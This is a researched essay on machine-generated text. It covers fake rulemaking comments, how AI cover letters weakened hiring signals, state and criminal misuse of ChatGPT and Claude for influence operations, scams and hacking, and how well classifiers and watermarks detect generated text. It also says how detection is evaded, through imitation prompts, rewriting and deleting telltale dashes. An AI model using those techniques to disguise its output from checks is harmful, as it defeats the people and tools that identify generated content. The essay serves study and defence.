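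An early test involved the public comments that American agencies invite before they decide on rules. Fake comments in the net neutrality dispute had been recognisable by their repeated formats. In 2019, Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* showed that GPT-2 could remove this weakness. Weiss built a program that submitted 1,001 generated comments on a proposed change to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They made up 55% of the 1,810 comments the agency received. Weiss then withdrew them.

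The website blocked one of the addresses Weiss was submitting from, but the others kept working. According to Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019), he also showed 26 comments to each of 108 people who had passed a test on recognising bots. They sorted the comments with 49% accuracy, no better than guessing.

It is less clear how much damage such comments do. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that the alarm about fake comments is overwrought and rests on a misunderstanding of what comments are for. An agency is supposed to consider the arguments and information people send in, not count votes, so repeating a good argument a thousand times does not make it better. This is a fair answer to the fear that a bot could outvote the public, but officials still have to find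 the good arguments. They can answer a thousand copies of a form letter once, whereas they have to read all of a thousand differently worded comments because each might contain a new point.

The number of letters matters to legislators because they use their mail to judge what voters care about. In a 2020 field experiment, described in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested how legislators' offices responded to letters written by GPT-3. Students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, including gun control, health care and taxes. The researchers used these letters to train GPT-3 to write more, then sent legislators both the students' letters and GPT-3's and counted the replies. Legislators replied to GPT-3's letters about 2 percentage points less often than to the students', and on three of the six issues there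 was no difference.

A reply is weak evidence that a letter had influence, since an office may answer nearly everything with a standard letter, and the experiment doesn't show that any legislator changed position. It does show that staff treated generated letters almost the same as human ones, at a time when few of them would have suspected a machine. Two hundred thoughtful letters about a bill used to mean that about two hundred people had each spent part of a day writing, but now one person could produce them all in an afternoon. If offices respond by trusting their mail less, voters who write their own letters will lose influence as well.

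The most detailed evidence that a signal has stopped working comes from the job market. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for programming jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job advertisement, and marked down proposals that the worker had copied from an earlier application. Human readers gave similar scores to a sample. Workers took under two minutes on average to write a proposal, so even a small effort can serve as a signal.

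Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by about $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Good English, a professional tone and a list of relevant skills had no clear value to employers on their own. Employers wanted evidence that the worker had read the advertisement, and they were right to, because workers who spent more time on an application were more likely to complete the job.

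In April 2023, the site introduced a tool that writes proposals automatically. The average tailoring score rose from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18, and the value of a better-tailored proposal fell from $26 to between $11 and $15. Tailoring also stopped predicting which hired workers would finish the job. Among proposals written with the tool, those with higher scores had taken less effort.

To estimate where this could lead, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before language models, then removed written proposals. In the model, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers lost almost nothing because they paid less for weaker workers, and the total value the market produced fell by only 1%. The able workers, who had no other good way to stand out, lost the most. These figures assume a complete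 loss of the signal, whereas in the real market about half of its value to employers survived.

A before-and-after comparison can pick up other changes that happened at the same time. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) reduced this problem by studying a platform where only some workers got access to an AI tool for cover letters. Access made letters better tailored. After the tool arrived, the correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%. The drop was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers, who seem to have realized quickly that the letters no longer meant much. Employers paid more attention to workers' past jobs instead. Work histories are much harder to generate than letters, but newcomers don't have them, and a good letter used to be their best chance.

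Some institutions have changed their rules instead. At the end of January 2026, the developers of curl, a free program that much other software uses to transfer data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws. A convincing report used to take hours of studying the code, which discouraged people from sending in guesses. With a language model, anyone could produce one in minutes, and the small team was spending its time disproving detailed accounts of flaws that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wanted to remove the incentive for badly researched reports, but the change also ended payments to researchers who find real flaws.

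## What misuse has been observed

Easily generated text can do damage even when all its users are honest, as employers found with job applications. In 2019 OpenAI was worried about dishonest users, so its case for withholding GPT-2 needed a fourth premise, that malicious actors would adopt such a model. Nobody can run a controlled trial on these actors, so the evidence comes from the forums where they talk, a propaganda site that switched to a language model partway through its operation, and companies that ban people for misuse and then publish accounts of it.

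### What researchers expected

Solaiman and colleagues sorted malicious actors into three tiers by skill and resources, and each tier should give different warning signs. Unskilled people tend to discuss their plans in public, so their interest should show up early in forum posts. Intelligence agencies don't, so detecting them requires watching for changes in their operations.

In January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, by Josh Goldstein, Girish Sastry and colleagues, gave more detailed scenarios of how language models might change who runs influence operations, how they run them and what they write. Lower costs could bring in more propagandists and give an advantage to firms that sell campaigns to clients. Existing campaigns could grow, and new tactics might become practical, such as a chatbot that argues with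 one target at a time. The writing could improve, especially where propagandists don't know the language or culture of their audience. Varied text could also make campaigns harder to discover.

These were possibilities and carried no dates. They are still useful, because most of them make claims that someone can check against later cases.

### Talk without action

After announcing GPT-2, OpenAI found people discussing misuse on public forums, but Solaiman and colleagues report that this discussion had declined by mid-May 2019. The participants showed little understanding of machine learning and no sign of having the resources to act on what they discussed. OpenAI thought they had been attracted by the press coverage, which its own announcement had prompted.

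Brown and colleagues repeated the exercise before publishing GPT-3 in 2020, checking forums about misinformation, malware and computer fraud. Since the spring of 2019 they had found fewer experiments with language models and no successful use of one. They also consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no discernible change in the operations of state-backed groups. Brown and colleagues suggested this was because nobody had convincingly shown that language models produced text better than existing methods, and because the models' output was hard to control. They warned that a more reliable model could change this.

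A lack of posts on public forums is weak evidence about people who never post there, so the analysts' opinion matters more for the top tier. For the bottom two tiers, the forums are decent evidence that GPT-2 attracted curiosity and little else.

From 2020, OpenAI could observe misuse more directly, because customers used GPT-3 through its servers and it could see their requests. The company had built its rules and monitoring around threats such as misleading political content. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it reported stopping hundreds of people who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than influence operations. These included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, which it had hardly planned for.

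The medical spam fits the five premises reasonably well, although it harms people's finances or health rather than an election. The racist role-play doesn't fit them, because the user knows that a machine is writing. OpenAI correctly predicted that people would misuse its models, but it was mostly wrong about what they would want from them.

### One propaganda site, before and after

The best before-and-after evidence comes from DC Weekly, a website with Russian ties that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, it mostly copied articles from real publications. Its operators then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant, and sometimes forgot to delete the model's remarks about its instructions.

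*Generative propaganda* (Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's output before and after it started using the model. With the model, the site published more articles on a broader range of topics. In a survey experiment, the later articles were about as persuasive and credible to readers as the earlier ones.

This case shows a propagandist adopting a language model in practice, which no laboratory study can offer. The results agree with the experiments on opinion, since the model let the site produce more articles without making each one more or less effective. But the comparison covers only one site, and the news changed at about the same time as the site's methods. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, within weeks of the switch, and any news site would have covered new subjects that autumn. The operators may also have decided to expand first, then adopted a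 language model to do it.

Publishing more articles does not necessarily attract more readers. DC Weekly's best-known story, which claimed that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid, relied on a video posted elsewhere. The rewritten news published around such stories mainly made the site look like a newspaper. This helps a propagandist, but copied news had the same effect before the site began using the model.

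### Reach, on a scale of one to six

OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024. By October 2025, it had disrupted more than 40 networks of all kinds, including hackers and fraudsters, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). It rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, some years before he joined the company. The categories run roughly as follows:

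1. The campaign stays on one platform and nobody outside it takes any notice.
2. It appears on several platforms, but real people hardly share it.
3. It reaches real communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media publish or repeat it.
5. A politician, celebrity or other prominent person responds to it or spreads it.
6. It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or calls for violence.

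Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reported that none of the first five operations OpenAI exposed rated higher than 2. The table shows seven cases from 2026, taken from four OpenAI reports: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026), and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October).

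| Month | Operation | What ChatGPT wrote | What people did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Short news articles, translations, batches of comments | Ran Facebook pages that posed as news outlets | Low 4 |
| February | Pro-Russian commentary in Africa | Long articles and social media posts | Edited drafts and invented an author with a doctorate | Low 4 |
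| February | Rybar, a Russian propaganda network | Posts and comments in several languages | Built up accounts with large followings | High 3 |
| June | Two Chinese campaigns about American technology policy | Short comments, with cartoons | Ran fake accounts on X | 1 |
| August | A pro-Russian "institute" that claimed to be Israeli | Social media posts and replies | Filled a website with other people's research | Low 3 |
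| October | A Russian campaign in Latin America | Mostly internal reports, plus some fake documents and scripts | Recruited researchers and impersonated a school authority | 5 |
| October | Iranian articles about the conflict with the United States | Improvements to articles, pitches to editors, batches of comments | Posed as seven journalists | 4 for the articles, 2 for the comments |

The ratings are based on the kinds of places a campaign's content reached and give little indication of how many people saw it. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, yet the network rates below the Argentine campaign, whose Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers and got fewer than ten reactions per post. The Argentine campaign rates higher because a few regional news sites carried its articles.

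### What the models contributed

In the Rybar case, OpenAI found something close to a natural experiment. One prompt produced seven tweets, and investigators later found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. A tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57.

The gap in views is about 2,600-fold and the gap in followers about 725-fold, so followers explain most of the difference in views. Luck, wording and the way X promotes posts could account for the rest. The six tweets came from the same model on the same day and had the same purpose, so the quality of the text is unlikely to have determined how widely they were seen. OpenAI drew the same conclusion, which agrees with what Nimmo had said two years earlier. Michigan Public (2024) quotes him as saying that an operation without a credible way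 to reach people will struggle, however much material it can generate.

The African campaign solved that problem by placing its long articles on African news sites run by others. Many carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with this byline and no credible evidence that he exists. The photograph published as his matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The user sometimes asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many people take as a sign of machine writing. At least once, somebody instead deleted the dashes from a finished article, which garbled the sentences.

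The International Burke Institute, exposed in August, shows how little generated text an influence campaign may need. It had a street address in Israel, a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia, and a list of experts that included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute's site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. An article on migration policy carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts as affiliates, none of whom had heard of it.

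The operators used ChatGPT only to promote the site's stolen papers and country reports on social media. Copying can be an alternative to generating text. A stolen paper from Cambridge University Press is free, needs no checking and is better than what most models would write about the China–Pakistan Economic Corridor. But anyone can search for the original, which is how the fraud was discovered. The site's own country reports also contained a telltale error. One referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", from a Slavic word for "traffic light", a mistake typical of older machine translation that a modern language model would probably have avoided.

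The Russian campaign in Latin America had the widest reach of any that OpenAI has exposed, but the model did only a small share of the writing. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the center's published material seems to have been original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

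The campaign received its rating of 5 for tricking schools in Lima. The operators say that in May 2026 they wrote to schools from an address that appeared to belong to the regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainian nationalists consider Bandera a hero, but he is reviled in Poland because his movement killed Poles. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting that people who professed support for Bandera be banned from entry.

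The operators could have done all of that in 2016, before ChatGPT existed. They needed a false email address, some knowledge of Polish and Ukrainian history and the ability to spot a grievance they could exploit. OpenAI learned of it from a report that the operators had asked ChatGPT to write. ChatGPT played a larger role in other parts of the campaign, where it wrote fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

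### Who the users are

Some campaigns have involved firms for hire, as predicted in the scenarios of 2023. A commercial contractor in Pakistan took part in the Argentine campaign, with instructions to make each fake account post 20 times a day. A private technology company with provincial governments as clients probably ran one of the two Chinese campaigns in the June report. The Iranian campaign also appeared to be commercial work, although OpenAI could not identify the firm.

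State agencies also used language models, often for surprisingly routine tasks. In February, OpenAI described a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described a campaign against dissidents and foreign critics with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and over time they mentioned more than 100 tactics. The organisation still employed hundreds of people despite having language models, whereas the third premise was that a model would replace expensive writers. Its staff forged documents, filed false complaints against dissidents' accounts and tried to intimidate critics.

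The same user asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and the posts OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular cartoon on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108.

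Fraud is the other large category of misuse. OpenAI's February report described a network in Cambodia that ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men. The network used ChatGPT to write its advertisements, and an automated chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Human staff then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate their messages, and persuaded the men to make larger and larger payments.

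OpenAI thinks this network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers' own messages suggest they made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. A second Cambodian group posed as lawyers who could recover money lost in earlier scams, and most often asked ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their victims. The FBI and at least one of the law firms the group impersonated have issued public warnings.

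These scams come closest to the harm that OpenAI predicted in 2019. The models helped sustain the weeks of replies in the victim's language that a romance scam depends on, whereas GPT-2 could produce only a fluent opening message. The receptionist is also a fair example of the one-to-one chatbot that Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues had imagined for propaganda, though here criminals used it for scams.

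Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a more alarming picture. It covers seven kinds of harm between December 2025 and August 2026, from influence operations and a network of fake dating apps to weapons and hacking. In one case, a group whose methods match those of Russian state espionage used Claude to automate most of a hacking campaign, including sending phishing emails and checking which ones had worked. People stepped in mainly to adjust the process. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, largely in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used one of its tools to take email records from at least eight.

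Claude had a larger role in this case than ChatGPT had in any of the influence operations, because the group used it to carry out steps of the attack as well as to write. Writing persuasive emails was a small part of the work. The result is also much easier to confirm, because there is better evidence when mailboxes are stolen than when opinions change.

Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer tell who is behind a hacking operation from its sophistication, because individuals now sustain campaigns that used to require a skilled team. If so, OpenAI's three tiers are no longer fully distinct for hacking. The influence cases don't show the same change. A lone amateur can now write like a professional propagandist, but most of the campaigns with any reach had accounts, staff or contacts that an amateur would lack.

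### What the reports leave out

Developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common each kind of misuse is. Companies have little reason to write at length about routine misuse, such as fake product reviews. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in some of the cases it reports. Its June report covers Chinese accounts that criticised data centres, which OpenAI needs, and others that attacked OpenAI itself. However, the company rated that activity in the lowest category and said it had found no sign of an effect on public opinion.

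The published cases also over-represent careless people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 careless and 100 careful groups misuse a model, and that its developer catches 40 of the careless groups and 5 of the careful ones. If the developer publishes all 45 cases, 89% will involve careless groups, even though only half of the groups misusing the model are careless. Readers would reasonably but wrongly conclude that propagandists are incompetent.

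The published cases are also biased in the opposite direction, because campaigns that many people see are more likely to attract investigators. Companies also share information with each other, and OpenAI began looking into the African campaign after a lead from Meta. A campaign that draws no public attention may escape the developer's notice too. The published cases could therefore overstate average reach and understate average skill, and nobody knows the size of either error.

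Each company sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI can see a draft email but often can't tell whether anyone sent it, as with a set of accounts, probably in China, that drafted flattering consultancy offers to American officials. Users also combine different companies' models. The person behind the African articles asked ChatGPT to modify an image that apparently came from Google's Gemini, and the Chinese police reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of open-weight models, running on the organisation's own machines.

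The largest gap in the evidence concerns open-weight models. No provider monitors a model that runs on a private computer, so investigators have no prompts to read and no accounts to ban. The careful groups in the invented example would have good reason to switch to such models. Investigators can still find their posts, but without the prompts they may be unable to tell that a model wrote them. OpenAI noted in June that it could not explain why two Chinese campaigns had used an American model, when the strategy it had described in February favoured Chinese ones.

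That choice exposed the users' prompts to OpenAI, an American company. When a propagandist asks ChatGPT to tidy up a memo, OpenAI receives the campaign's internal records. It would not have seen the prompts of someone running a downloaded copy of GPT-2. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who worked on the DC Weekly study, told NPR that the Russians in Latin America had used AI to save themselves work and that it helped get them caught. People gave this risk little thought in the 2019 debate because they were discussing a model that users would download.

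Those internal records are still poor evidence of success. Staff who report to a boss have an incentive to exaggerate, and the Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that their claims "cannot be taken at face value". Follower counts can also mislead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a campaign whose only substantial account had 17,000 followers. That account had been created under another name in 2014 and then stopped posting for years, which is typical of a stolen account.

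### How much difference the models made

By 2026 the fourth premise was true in its basic form, since states, contractors and criminals were all using language models. How much the models helped them is much harder to establish. OpenAI said in October that the two campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, though AI had made some of the work easier.

The campaigns' ratings have risen since 2024, from no higher than 2 to a 4 and then a 5. This is better explained by where the campaigns placed their material than by better models. In a review of 30 covert operations, OpenAI found that those that got stories into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) had already described a Chinese actor placing long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American outlets, the first time the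 company had seen a Chinese actor do this.

Experts disagree about how worried to be. Tadepalli, Simon and Altay are sceptical, while DiResta, who helped write the 2023 scenarios, leaves open the effect on public opinion. DiResta's position seems right given the evidence from these cases, because the Breakout Scale only tracks who repeated a story and none of the reports measured what readers came to believe.

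The Iranian articles are the hardest case for the sceptics' argument that audiences are scarcer than text. Linvill thinks AI did more than save the operators effort, because it gave them English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an Iranian group would have struggled to write a few years ago. If he is right, the quality of the writing helped win the audience. The operators got almost 100 articles published or republished under the names of seven invented journalists, and one of the outlets had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook.

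Some of those placements were less impressive than they sound because they didn't need an editor's approval. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can sign up and post. Other outlets chose to publish the articles. NPR cites a count of at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors in the Middle East Monitor, a British site.

The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so even 100 of them, including reprints, would be only six or seven a month. One fluent writer could have produced that many in 2019 without a model. The Iranian operators seem to have gained a command of English that they lacked. When they used ChatGPT to generate batches of comments in English and Persian, hardly anyone replied.

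## Whether software can identify generated text

The fifth premise of the case for withholding GPT-2 is that the time gained by holding a model back does more good than the delay does harm. Defenders could use that time to build detectors, software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. If detectors work, a few months' delay lets platforms, schools and newspapers prepare, but the benefit soon runs out if a detector built for one model fails on the next.

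Detectors are also far cheaper than the panel of expert readers, who would charge $100,000 to check 10,000 reviews. Software would check them for $16 to $40, based on the prices for short passages at three commercial detectors reported in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025).

### Trained classifiers

To build a classifier, a developer trains a program on texts labeled as human or generated so that it gives the generated ones higher scores. The developer then sets a threshold, and the program flags every text that scores above it. A lower threshold flags more generated text but also more human writing.

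OpenAI's first detector, in 2019, used only the frequencies of single words and two-word phrases. Half the test texts came from GPT-2, so guessing would have been 50% accurate. Solaiman and colleagues report 74% accuracy on the full GPT-2 with plain sampling, and 93% when sampling was limited to the 40 most likely tokens. Excluding rare tokens leaves a gap in the vocabulary that a simple word count can detect. People find such text harder to identify, because text without odd words looks more human to them.

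OpenAI then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. This detector was about 95% accurate on long passages from the full GPT-2, but less than 90% accurate on texts shorter than about 70 words. Accuracy also depended on the sampling method. A detector trained on GPT-2's top-k text was 99% accurate on other top-k text, but 50% accurate, no better than chance, on text from plain sampling. Training on nucleus samples mostly solved this problem, giving 94% to 96% accuracy on the full model's text under all three sampling methods.

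Earlier in 2019, Rowan Zellers and colleagues had introduced Grover, a model that writes news stories, in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They also turned Grover into a detector, which identified Grover's own stories with 92% accuracy. They argued that the best defence against a generator is the generator itself, so researchers should release such models. If they were right, OpenAI had also withheld the best defence against its model when it withheld the model.

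OpenAI, by contrast, found that RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 of equal size did, perhaps because RoBERTa uses the words on both sides of each position while GPT-2 uses only the words before it. Defenders therefore needed GPT-2's output more than the model itself, and OpenAI had published plenty of output in May. This is probably the best evidence that delaying the model's release had some defensive use.

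The detectors did not stay accurate. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas tested a RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2's output, and at the middle threshold it flagged 95% of human-written passages as generated.

### Testing how probable a text is

Some detectors need no training examples. They use a language model to measure how probable each token in the text is. Generated text tends to contain more probable tokens than human writing, so its perplexity is usually lower.

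GLTR, a tool that Sebastian Gehrmann and colleagues released in 2019, helps readers spot generated text by colouring each word according to its rank among a language model's predictions for the next word. Words in the top ten are green, the rest of the top hundred yellow, the rest of the top thousand red, and anything lower purple. Generated text is mostly green, while human writing usually has more red and purple. According to Solaiman and colleagues, GLTR raised untrained readers' accuracy in detecting generated text from 54% to 72%.

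Software can also apply a simple cutoff to the probability a language model assigns to the whole text. OpenAI tried this on GPT-2's top-k samples and got 83% to 85% accuracy, worse than counting words. Accuracy fell to 76% when OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews but kept the original model as the detector. A basic weakness of the cutoff is that probability depends on the subject as well as the writer, so a weather report is predictable whether a person or a model writes it.

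DetectGPT, by Eric Mitchell and colleagues (2023), avoids some of this problem by comparing a text with altered copies of itself:

1. A second model makes many copies of the passage, each with a few phrases changed.
2. The detector computes the log probability of the original and of every copy.
3. It subtracts the copies' average from the original's value, and flags the passage if the difference is large.

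Suppose a generated passage has a log probability of −120 and its copies average −135. The difference is 15, because the generator had already picked likely words and nearly any change made the passage less likely. A human passage might have −180 and copies averaging −182, a difference of only 2, since a person's wording is not especially close to what the model would have chosen. (These numbers are invented.)

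Such tests work best with the probabilities from the model that generated the text. Companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal these probabilities, so an investigator usually has to use another model and hope it is similar.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the developer adds during generation and can test for later. *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), gives the standard example. Before generating each token, the program uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random, for instance into two halves. It slightly raises the scores of the tokens in one half, the favoured list, and then samples as usual. Readers notice nothing odd because both halves contain plenty of suitable words.

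Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the favoured tokens, without needing the model. A person who has never seen the lists should land on a favoured token about half the time. In 200 tokens that makes 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. If the count is 140, then

z = (140 − 100) ÷ 7.07 ≈ 5.7

Human text would reach a score that high by chance roughly once in a hundred million tries. One can calculate this test's false-positive rate, whereas for other detectors one can only estimate it from samples of human writing. However, the test is less reliable on short text. A 25-token comment with the same 70% of favoured tokens has a z of only 2, and about one in 44 human comments of that length would score at least as high by chance.

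Raising some tokens' scores changes the model's probabilities, which could make the writing slightly worse. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, puts the watermark into the random choice of tokens instead. The program draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities and uses a key to assign them random scores. It then compares the candidates in pairs over several rounds, keeping the higher-scoring one each time, and the last one left becomes the next token. Likely tokens are drawn more often, so they also win more often, and in the standard version each token keeps its original probability when averaged over all keys. The detector checks whether the tokens' scores are higher than chance would produce. Google tried the system on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no meaningful difference in how users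 rated watermarked and unwatermarked text.

Both methods work only where the text could plausibly continue in more than one way. A list of capital cities, for example, leaves almost no room for a watermark. A watermark also identifies only text from a system that adds it, so the absence of a watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Commercial detectors now do very well on text that a chat model writes from a plain request. Jabarian and Imas matched 1,992 human passages from before 2020 with versions by each of four models. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the detectors available in June 2026 on 495 human passages and on two sets of 297 generated ones. The models wrote one set from a short prompt and the other by imitating a particular author after seeing five of that author's passages.

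| Detector | Human text flagged, 2025 | Generated text missed, 2025 | Human text flagged, 2026 | Missed, short prompt, 2026 | Missed, imitation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1–3% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |

The 2025 columns use the middle threshold for every detector, which puts Originality.ai at a disadvantage. It missed far fewer generated texts when Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre.

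*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human and 200 generated texts. A perfect score on 200 texts is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, a university checking 50,000 essays could misclassify as many as about 750.

Imitation made all three detectors worse, especially in scientific writing, where they missed between 24% and 29%. Rewriting can have a much larger effect. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used the same version of Pangram as Epoch AI. They had 23 models reduce abstracts from a scientific journal to their key points, then expand the points into new abstracts. Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer,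 an open-weight model from Meta. A rewritten abstract keeps the scientist's facts and argument, so it probably shows fewer of a chat model's habits than text the model composes freely.

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the same model they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. Detectors trained only on earlier models from the same company still caught over 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 models, but caught 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer. A detector trained on GPT-4 and never updated caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI model tested.

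The detectors failed when a new model's vocabulary differed sharply from that of its predecessors, so a detector can work well for two years and fail the day after a release. They could also fail on older models, as when detectors trained on OpenAI's three newest models caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites. For the fifth premise, time before a release is therefore useful to defenders mainly if they get samples from the new model, and they will need new samples for the next one.

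### When most of the texts are human

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about half of the texts it flags. Suppose a website receives 10,000 reviews, 500 of them generated, and uses a detector that is right 95% of the time on each kind. It correctly flags 475 of the generated reviews. It also flags 5% of the 9,500 human-written reviews, which is another 475, so half of the flagged reviews are human-written.

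The problem comes from the small share of generated reviews. If half of the 10,000 were generated, the same detector would make 4,750 correct flags and 250 wrong ones. A website can't choose how many fakes it receives, but it can choose a detector that flags fewer human texts:

| Human texts flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
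| 1% | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 475 | about 10 | 98% |
| 0.02% | 475 | about 2 | 99.6% |

The last row uses Pangram's false-positive rate on the human abstracts, and on that evidence the base-rate problem has nearly gone away for the best detector. But the table still assumes that the detector catches 95% of generated texts. If Muse-Glimmer had rewritten all 500 of those texts and the detector did as badly as Pangram did on Muse-Glimmer's abstracts, its flags would still be trustworthy, but it would catch only about 101 texts and miss 399.

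Adding more detectors doesn't remove this trade-off. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each model, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught at least 98.6% of each model's rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. In the example of 10,000 texts, that would mean about 1,130 wrong flags, more than twice as many as correct ones. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

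Repeated checks also increase a student's risk of being wrongly flagged. If a detector flags 1% of human-written essays and its errors are independent, a student who submits 20 essays during a degree has an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. The false-positive rate also depends on how people interpret the result. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero seldom labelled human essays "AI", but their false-positive rates rose considerably if the label "mixed" was also counted.

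### Writers whom detectors wrongly flag

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by Chinese students and 88 by American eighth-graders. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the Americans'. It also reports that all seven flagged the same 19.8% of the Chinese students' essays.

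The likely reason is that people with a smaller vocabulary use more predictable words, which lowers perplexity. A follow-up experiment, also reported in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), supports this. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the Chinese students' essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them, and when it simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that OpenAI had held back its own detector partly because it might harm people writing in a second language.

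The 61% figure probably doesn't describe the best detectors of 2026. Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech with three detectors, one of them commercial, and found no systematic bias. This result may not hold in English, because non-native writers of Czech make grammatical mistakes that raise perplexity, which made their essays look less machine-like than those of native speakers. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, reported a significant gap in English only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), but it was reporting on its own product. The abstracts that Nakajima and Mizuno used provide better evidence, since a detector that flags one in 5,000 can't be flagging a large share of any large group of those authors. However, journal abstracts are more polished than student essays.

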